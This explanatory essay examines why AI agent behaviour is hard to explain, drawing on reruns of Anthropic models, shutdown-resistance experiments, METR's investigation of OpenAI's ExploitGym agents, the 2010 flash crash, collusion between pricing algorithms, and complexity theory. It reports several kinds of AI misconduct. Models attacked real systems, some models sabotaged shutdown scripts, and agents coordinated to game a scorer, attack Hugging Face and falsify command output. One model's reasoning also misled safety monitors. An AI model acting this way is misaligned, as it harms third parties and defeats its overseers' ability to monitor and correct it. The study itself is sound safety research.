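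Reruns can also show that an outcome was partly luck. In its July report, Anthropic said that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. The company suggested that more advanced models might respond better. But when the researchers reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of cases. It never stopped when they replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

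The cause given in the July account was therefore real, but it led to the outcome far less reliably than the account suggested. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 90% chance within 400. If its decisions were closely linked, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

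The reruns also showed a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its actions. Just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the malicious package, the researchers added signs that the model was on the real internet. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

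The method has several weaknesses. Each rerun keeps the earlier part of the record fixed, including any harmful steps the agent has already taken, so a rerun that starts late in the record can't show whether the agent would have got into that position again. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the results of tool calls. Claude models also classified many of the outcomes, and the researchers couldn't check every classification by hand. They are more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

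Anthropic nevertheless trusts reruns less than a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This is surprising, since the company also says it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs in July, when it concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief.

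### The dispute over shutdown

Changing one thing at a time has also helped clarify a dispute about whether some models resist being shut down. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI, reported in 2025 that they do. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. One possible explanation was that the models had something like a drive to survive.

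Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated a similar set-up in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They suspected that the instructions conflicted, because the model had to submit answers to all the problems to complete its task but couldn't if it let the machine shut down. They varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version.

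| Version | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. In the first row, 7% of runs met this standard. In many of the other 93%, the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage the shutdown. In the second version, the failed runs included some in which the model tried to disable or rename the shutdown script and others in which it only looked at its files.

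The model's reasoning fits the researchers' explanation. Whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions worked equally well for o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

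Palisade's later experiments supported part of this conclusion. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that the wording of the instructions mattered, though clearer wording didn't eliminate resistance. Oddly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. When Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own set-up, it worked less well than their own wording. Both groups connect the resistance to unfinished tasks.

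A commenter on the Google DeepMind post raised a stronger objection to treating the behaviour as a simple misunderstanding. The commenter argued that a model may work out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal, and comply only because an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. The same reasoning could then lead to harmful actions not covered by any instruction. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment provided no real evidence of such a tendency. The commenter answered that the task-driven reasoning was exactly what worried people.

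The experiment can't settle this disagreement. The model complied with shutdown after finishing its task, whereas we might expect a model with a strong drive to survive to resist even then. But a model that avoids shutdown only to finish its task would also comply at that point. The reruns show convincingly that clearer instructions would have changed the action, but not what the model would do under a different conflict. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

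### More records than anyone can read

A developer must find the relevant run before she can rerun an agent from a chosen point in it. The full record of a run, including its inputs, reasoning, actions and results, is called a trajectory. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and one that the company examined closely contained more than 2,000 actions.

In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 trajectories from cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, because there were too many for people to read quickly. The search led Anthropic to the first three incidents but missed a set of trajectories in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The missed set contained the fourth incident,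 which had happened in January.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million trajectories. A first scan flagged 9.2 million trajectories, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these. A person spending five minutes on each would need nearly 400 years of full-time work, and five minutes isn't long enough to follow a run that lasted a day.

This second search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is only somewhat reassuring, because Anthropic already knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. The second search also covered only runs that the first scan had flagged, so it would have missed any harmful run without the signs that scan looked for.

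An AI reviewer can also be misled by the text it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Anthropic's own staff had accepted the same explanation in July.

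### Investigating motives and training

Finding the right trajectory and rerunning it can explain an action in terms of the agent's context, but not why this model responded to that context the way it did. On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for answering that question, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review the investigations. They would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were in place, how the agent's reasoning changed during the run, and whether it tried to deceive anyone. They would also ask whether it would have done something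 worse in other circumstances. The aim is to identify the "motives" behind the action, roughly the tendencies that would also show up in other situations.

People disagree about how much these motives matter. Scientific American quotes one expert, Mitchell, who objects to calling the agents in the 2026 incidents rogue: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." On this view, the agents acted as they did mainly because of the people who set the task and supplied the tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that agents repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful.

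Anthropic's reruns suggest that both the task and the model mattered. When researchers changed the research model's instructions so that it could abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns after its original target went down. A different task would therefore have prevented that attack. The effect of changing the model depended on the situation, just as the effect of the reminder depended on where it appeared. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it declined to proceed in about 23% of single-turn reruns, while Claude Opus 5, given the same history, declined every time. But when given the research model's history, Opus 5 almost never declined.

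In the second part of METR's proposal, investigators would examine how training produced the behaviour. They would look for training runs that rewarded it and check whether similar incidents had occurred during training. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, see complete records, search the training data and interview staff. METR also suggests retraining models without parts of their data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

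Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR wide access for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI told ITPro (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*) that the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and that OpenAI was developing its own framework.

Anthropic's attempt to trace the behaviour to training shows how hard this may be. Its researchers looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no single root cause. They found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but these didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests the training wasn't directly rewarding it. Adding more exercises designed to encourage good behaviour reduced the bias on a separate test, but this doesn't show that a lack of such exercises caused the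 bias.

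## Why groups of interacting agents are harder to explain than their members

Rerunning the log agent from a chosen point works because its developer can keep all its inputs the same. This gets harder when some of those inputs come from other agents. Suppose a second agent, which summarises meetings, wrote the note saying that the team was happy for old logs to go, and a third filled the disk by copying a backup onto it. The log agent's record includes the note and the full disk, but doesn't show why the note was written or why the disk filled up. To find out, the developer needs the other two agents' records, which may lead her to more agents.

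She also can't change one agent and assume that the others will behave as before. If she instructs the log agent to ask before deleting anything, its question becomes part of the second agent's input, and the answer may affect what the third agent does. Each agent's history *h* contains the other agents' actions, so even someone who knew every policy exactly would have to work out how the agents respond to one another. As with weak emergence, there may be no quicker way to do this than to run the whole system.

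### Two learners playing rock-paper-scissors

Two very simple agents are enough to cause trouble. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer modelled two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by playing each other. Each player has a probability for each of the three moves and shifts towards the moves that pay best. If *x* is the probability of one move, it changes at the rate

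d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (average payoff of that move − average payoff of all the player's moves).

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. The first player chooses each move a third of the time, and the second plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this opponent, paper averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, rock averages 0 and scissors averages −0.25. The first player therefore shifts from scissors towards paper. Scissors then scores better for the second player, who shifts towards it, and this makes rock score better for the first.

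When ties earn no reward, the players keep adjusting to each other in a regular pattern. Sato and colleagues then gave one player a small reward for a tie and the other a small penalty. From some starting points the pattern was still regular, but from others it became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting probabilities grew exponentially. If such a difference doubled every ten units of time, an error of one part in a billion would be too large to ignore after 300 units.

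The model contains no randomness, and four numbers describe its whole state: two probabilities for each player, from which the third follows. A developer could read both players' rules in a minute and still be unable to predict how either would play much later. She could easily explain a short stretch of play, for example by saying that paper became more common because the opponent was playing too much rock. Many other games settle down when simple learners play them, so the result shows only that interaction can make long-run behavior this hard to predict.

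### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September, in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It starts with E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index.

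| New York time | What happened, according to the regulators |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | An investment fund's program starts to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, start selling the contracts they have just bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | These traders pass over 27,000 contracts back and forth, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
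| 2:45:28 pm | The exchange automatically pauses trading in E-minis for five seconds, after which the price steadies and recovers |
| 2:40 to 3:00 pm | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some for a penny |

The fund had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. But high-frequency traders who pass the same contracts around also add to the volume. If they raised it to 40,000, the program would sell 3,600, although nobody new wanted to buy. Each program was following its own rule, and the regulators thought the combination had left the market with very few buyers.

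Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, studied the same afternoon using confidential records that identified the account behind each trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. If so, a developer who checked one of these programs for unusual behaviour during the crash would have found none, because the change was in the market around it.

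Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued in *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* that orders had become dangerously one-sided before the crash, which drove away the firms that normally stand ready to buy. Andersen and Bondarenko (2014) replied in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* that the measure behind this claim peaked only after the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, pointed to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps E-mini prices in line with those of a fund tracking the same index.

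In 2015, US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) concluded in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash.

Some of these accounts are compatible, since removing any one of several factors might have prevented the crash, as with the delivery robot's two updates. But they imply different repairs, such as limiting large sell programs or linking markets more closely, and nobody can rerun that afternoon without the fund's program to see whether prices would have held. The nearest thing to an experiment is the five-second pause, after which prices recovered. That fits the idea that the programs were driving each other, though other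 things may also have changed in those seconds.

### How pricing algorithms learned to punish price cuts

Researchers can learn much more when they control all the agents. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products and let learning algorithms set their prices. The algorithms could communicate only through their prices, and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

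Both used Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and could observe the two prices from the previous period, of which there are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations. For every combination *s* and every price *a* it might charge next, it stored an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of its long-run profit, which makes 3,375 numbers in all. After each period it updated one of them:

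new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × (profit + δ × best *Q* in the next situation).

Here α controls how fast the algorithms learn, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. At first the algorithms mostly tried prices at random, and over time they increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

In the main version, each firm's costs were 1 per unit. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and two firms acting as a single monopoly would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms usually settled in between. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

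profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

and found average gains of roughly 70% to 90% across a wide range of settings.

High prices alone don't show why the algorithms charged them. The algorithms might have learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival retaliates, or they might have failed to discover that a lower price would bring in more customers. To find out, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in response. Over the next several periods, both raised their prices back to near the original level.

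The paper's demand formula shows why this response discourages price cuts. If both firms charge 1.80, each earns about 0.33 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.80, the firm that cut earns 0.36. But if both charge 1.50 in the next period, it earns only 0.23, so it loses more than it gained even before prices recover.

The forced cut revealed behavior that did not appear in normal operation, because neither algorithm was cutting its price any more. A developer with one firm's table could have looked up how its algorithm would respond to a cheaper rival. But to explain why her own prices stayed high, she would also have needed the rival's table, because the rival's response made undercutting unprofitable.

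Economists still disagree about what the algorithms learned. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that such high prices can come from algorithms that stop exploring too early and get stuck. The forced cut is good evidence that the algorithms learned to respond to price cuts, but poor exploration may still have helped produce that response.

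### Finding the agent and the step that failed

A team of language models that pass work to each other in ordinary English is much harder to check than a table of 3,375 numbers. When such a team fails at a task, its developer wants to know which agent made the mistake and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have made the task succeed. If several mistakes qualify, they blame the earliest.

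Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, and were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then asked language models, mainly GPT-4o, to find which agent's mistake caused each failure. The models read the log all at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly narrowed it to the half they judged to contain the mistake.

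The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 21% for random guessing. The best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time, hardly better than the 12% or so from guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the models almost never found the step. They did better at spotting a pattern over many failures. In one team of specialists, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer could use this to decide which agent to improve, even if she couldn't trust the explanation of any single failure.

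Part of the difficulty was that the logs contained what each agent had written but not what it had received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that the missing inputs make at least 21% of the 184 cases impossible to settle reliably. They collected 220 new failures with complete records, including some from a single agent whose parts do separate jobs. An AI investigator found the right step in 17% of cases when it had only the outputs. When it had the full records and the correct answer to the task, it found the step in 30% and the agent or part in 66%. It found the step in 33% when it could also rerun the system from suspicious points.

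Chen and colleagues also define the step at fault differently. Suppose a research agent invents a population figure at step 3, and at step 5 a checking agent, whose job is to catch such errors, approves it. Zhang and colleagues would call step 3 the decisive mistake, because it is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the task. Chen and colleagues would blame step 5, because the team could still have recovered until then. Both agents contributed, and a developer might want to repair either one. Some of the disagreement about who failed is therefore about how to assign responsibility, and better records won't resolve it.

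Later methods have improved the scores without closing the gap between agent accuracy and step accuracy. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tracks how an error spreads from one step to the next. It reports the best results yet for finding the step in the 184 original failures, but every method it compares is still markedly less accurate at identifying the step than the agent. *DCFA* (2026) does not report agent accuracy, because the right agent is easy to guess when a team has only a few.

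Most of these methods use a model to predict what would have happened if a step had been different. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead reruns the step many times, as the log agent's developer did, and uses the Shapley value to divide responsibility among steps that interact. This approach seems the most promising, but the evidence for it so far comes from artificial cases where the researchers already knew the cause.

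### About 1,200 agents and one message board

These benchmarks involve small teams that developers built to work together. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, intending to keep each one isolated. Many of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to explain why. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, mostly studying events from 7 to 13 July.

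About 1,200 agents used the message board that week and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, which ExploitGym's creators had not intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat.

An agent's behaviour often makes little sense without the messages on the board. One agent had most of its budget left but agreed to end its run with an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task. Someone who read only that agent's record might suspect a malfunction. The messages show that other agents had pressed it to go ahead because the rest could learn from the result how the test was scored. The agent had also concluded that it was unlikely to pass anyway, because it had already seen the answer to its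 task by improper means.

That conclusion rested on a mistake that many agents shared. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answer to any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check their records to see how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. Agents who joined later picked up the same expectation from the board, and much of the activity over the following days was an attempt to fool the nonexistent check.

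Agents also passed instructions to each other. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. To explain an action by one of those nine, an investigator might have to trace the request back through several other runs.

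### What the investigators established and what they inferred

METR built this picture from records that were at first very incomplete. After the first visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators initially took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a collective project. On their third visit, when they had about 1,300 transcripts, they learned that it was part of an agent's name. They then picked 100 messages at random to test how complete the new set was. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author.

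The main findings rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | A count from a copy of the message board |
| About 1,200 agents used the board | A text search of OpenAI's records |
| About 700 joined the attack | An AI model's classification of the transcripts |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | An AI model's reading of 100 agents' written reasoning |
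| No agent managed to erase earlier parts of its record | AI searches that found no successful case |

The evidence on motives covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI analyst gave each agent as many motive labels as seemed to apply. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and only 21 in helping other agents. Agents averaged nearly four labels each, so these counts do little to separate one motive from another. When the analyst had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%.

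METR says it didn't have time to inspect these labels carefully. The short summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the scorer as the most common reason without this caveat. The labels also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual reasons. The conclusion is still plausible, because much of the board's earlier activity was also about the scorer. But the hundred agents joined an attack already under way, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it.

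Some of the records were false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had deliberately made a command appear to do something other than what it did. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have returned the word "REAL" but appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". An earlier search for deception had missed them. More careful falsifications would be harder to find, so METR can't rule out that some remain. Other parts of the records were missing because technical resets had wiped them. In one transcript, the agent found messages under its own name that it had no record of sending.

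Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, some of which contained errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

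METR also found that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts were lying, but are not confident they would have noticed lies. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack.

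The most useful check would have been to rerun the agents with one message removed, as Anthropic had done with its own models' runs. The investigators couldn't do this because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind most of the activity. They could report what the agents had written and in what order, but they couldn't measure how much any single message had mattered.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not include how training had produced the behaviour. One researcher pointed out that training had rewarded the agents for collaborating in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on the board, but testing this was out of scope. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents all stopped early on 12 July. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, but METR says nothing important to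 its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

### When the records belong to different organisations

OpenAI at least owned the agents and most of the records. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. They warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

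An interaction between agents is harder to explain when different parties run them, because each party can usually inspect only its own agent. Suppose a shop's purchasing agent accepts a supplier's price that is far too high. The shop can see the messages from the supplier's agent but not its instructions, memory or model, and it can't rerun the negotiation without the supplier's help. The supplier may refuse, since the records could reveal the lowest price it would accept. On the open internet, the shop may not even know who runs the other agent, or whether they have since replaced its model.

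After the flash crash, regulators could demand records from the firms involved, but still took almost five months to publish their account. Researchers without such powers have to infer even the basic facts. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This is consistent with what Calvano and colleagues found in their simulations, but Assad, Clark and colleagues couldn't force one station to cut its price and watch how the other responded.

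## Whether the opacity is a matter of principle or of present methods

The researchers who studied German petrol stations lacked access to the software, and those who look inside language models lack reliable tools. Both problems could shrink with time. But according to several arguments, most of them mathematical, some opacity would remain however good the access and the tools became. Other writers doubt that AI is more opaque than people, that developers have to build opaque systems, or that companies' claims of opacity should be believed.

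### No general test for what programs do

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide, for every computer program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. "Non-trivial" means only that some programs have it and others don't. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, lists Rice's theorem among the established results that bear on how far people can predict AI. Applied to the agent that deleted the logs, the argument would be:

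1. An AI agent is a computer program.
2. No method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever delete a certain folder.
3. So no method can tell whether this agent will ever delete the folder.

To see why the second premise is true, suppose a checker always gave the right answer. We could wrap any program in a new one that runs the original without access to the folder, then deletes the folder if the original finishes. The checker's answer for the new program would show whether the original ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

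The conclusion doesn't follow, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. A particular program can still be easy to check. For example, anyone who reads the rule-based cleaning robot's two instructions can tell that it will never delete a folder.

The proof also relies on programs that may run forever. A standard language model with fixed weights does a limited amount of calculation for each token and accepts inputs of limited length. If developers also stop the agent after 1,000 steps, a run can go only finitely many ways, and a checker could in theory work through all of them, as a developer could with the small networks that added numbers modulo 59.

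For a language model, the finite number is too large to be of any use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible inputs of just 20 tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The reply therefore disposes of the proof that checking is impossible, but a developer still needs a method far quicker than trying every case. (Computational irreducibility, which Yampolskiy cites beside Rice's theorem, raises the same question about shortcuts.)

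### How long it takes to find an explanation

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square. If the work doubles with every added input, even a problem with 100 inputs takes too much work to solve in practice.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this theory to study how hard it is to explain a single decision. They compared neural networks with two simpler kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram, a more general form of decision tree, checks one input after another until it reaches an answer.

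Suppose a perceptron controls the cleaning robot. It adds 3 points if the room is dark, 2 if the battery is low and 1 if the dust filter is full, and the robot leaves if the total is at least 4. One afternoon all three are true, so the total is 6 and the robot leaves. Its developer could ask four questions about this decision:

- **What is the smallest change that would have reversed it?** Turning on the light would have been enough, because the total would have fallen to 3.
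- **What is the smallest set of facts that guaranteed it?** Two facts are enough. A dark room and a low battery add up to 5, whatever the state of the filter.
- **Does a proposed set of facts guarantee it?** Darkness alone doesn't, since 3 is below the threshold.
- **How often would the robot leave if only some facts were fixed?** In a dark room, it leaves in three of the four combinations of battery and filter.

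With three inputs, these questions are trivial. Barceló and colleagues worked out how the difficulty grows for larger models:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set of facts | NP-complete | Tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed set | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
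| Counting combinations | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

We can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, we can quickly check a counterexample, such as a combination of the remaining inputs that reverses the decision. Researchers believe the problems marked Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete are harder still. Most also believe no quick method exists for any of these problems, but nobody has proved it.

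A program can easily find the smallest set of inputs to reverse in order to change a perceptron's decision, because each input contributes separately. It ranks the inputs by importance and reverses them in that order until the decision changes. In a neural network, the effect of one input may depend on the others, so there may be no useful ranking. The program may have to try combinations, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs from 100.

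These results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models, but they also show that no type of model makes every question easy. Finding the smallest sufficient set of facts is NP-complete even for a decision tree, which most people would call readable. Counting combinations is as hard for perceptrons as for networks, although only perceptrons allow a quick and accurate estimate of the count.

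Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the inside of a network. They looked for circuits, which here are sets of neurons. One problem is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input when all the other neurons are removed. This is NP-complete, and it is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. The problem remains intractable for shallow networks and under all five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered. A network with only 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of neurons, too many for a program to try them all.

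Some related problems are tractable. A program can quickly find neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, even if those neurons must also affect the output. It can also find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary, but may contain many unnecessary ones. To find one, a program could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method works similarly. They think this explains why it often produces interesting circuits, and why those circuits contain unnecessary parts and fail on inputs outside the tests.

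Even if explaining a decision means solving one of the hard problems, people may still be able to explain the decisions of large networks, mainly because the hardness results describe worst cases. A problem can be NP-complete even if nearly all the cases people meet are easy. To prove that finding the smallest change is hard, Barceló and colleagues constructed networks that encode a difficult puzzle about graphs. A network trained to clean floors may be nothing like these, and the researchers acknowledge that their focus on worst cases is a limitation. Programs for solving NP-complete logic puzzles work reasonably well in practice, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using them to search for circuits that explain one input.

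However, Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are much easier than the worst cases, citing the disappointing results of existing search methods. This evidence seems fairly weak. The methods may be poor, or single neurons may be the wrong units to search, since most neurons in language models have several meanings.

Developers also rarely need the smallest explanation. The cleaning robot's developer found out about the curtains by changing one sensor reading at a time, which takes only as many reruns as there are readings. She might have missed a cause that involved five readings together, but she didn't have to solve an NP-complete problem to learn something useful.

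Still, these results don't depend on today's tools. If the standard assumptions are true, an AI investigator far more capable than any person would also be too slow in some cases. Nobody knows how often a developer's questions are among those cases.

### Predicting a better player

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, observed that authors run into trouble when they try to write about intelligences greater than their own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

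1. Someone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves herself.
2. She would then play at least as well as Deep Blue.
3. But Deep Blue is a better player than she is.
4. So she can't predict every move it would make.

Arbital, an online reference site, limits the argument to people who predict "without machine aid". A programmer with a second copy of Deep Blue could run it on the same position and learn the move in advance, if both copies did the same calculation. The argument also shows only that an unaided programmer would miss some moves. She might correctly predict nine moves out of ten, such as obvious recaptures, and lose because of the tenth.

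Yampolskiy makes a much stronger claim, that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could also make them, and so would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

His proof doesn't support this conclusion. A programmer who learns Deep Blue's moves by running a copy hasn't become a better chess player, so accurate prediction doesn't require equal intelligence. A system can also be safe in some respects even if nobody can predict each of its actions. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't say where it would move next, but they could make sure it considered only legal moves.

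Another reply is that we can often predict the result of a process without predicting the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing chess against a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell them apart, so he would guess the same move for either in any given position, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes the general pattern, in which we become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of their final outcome as the program becomes more capable.

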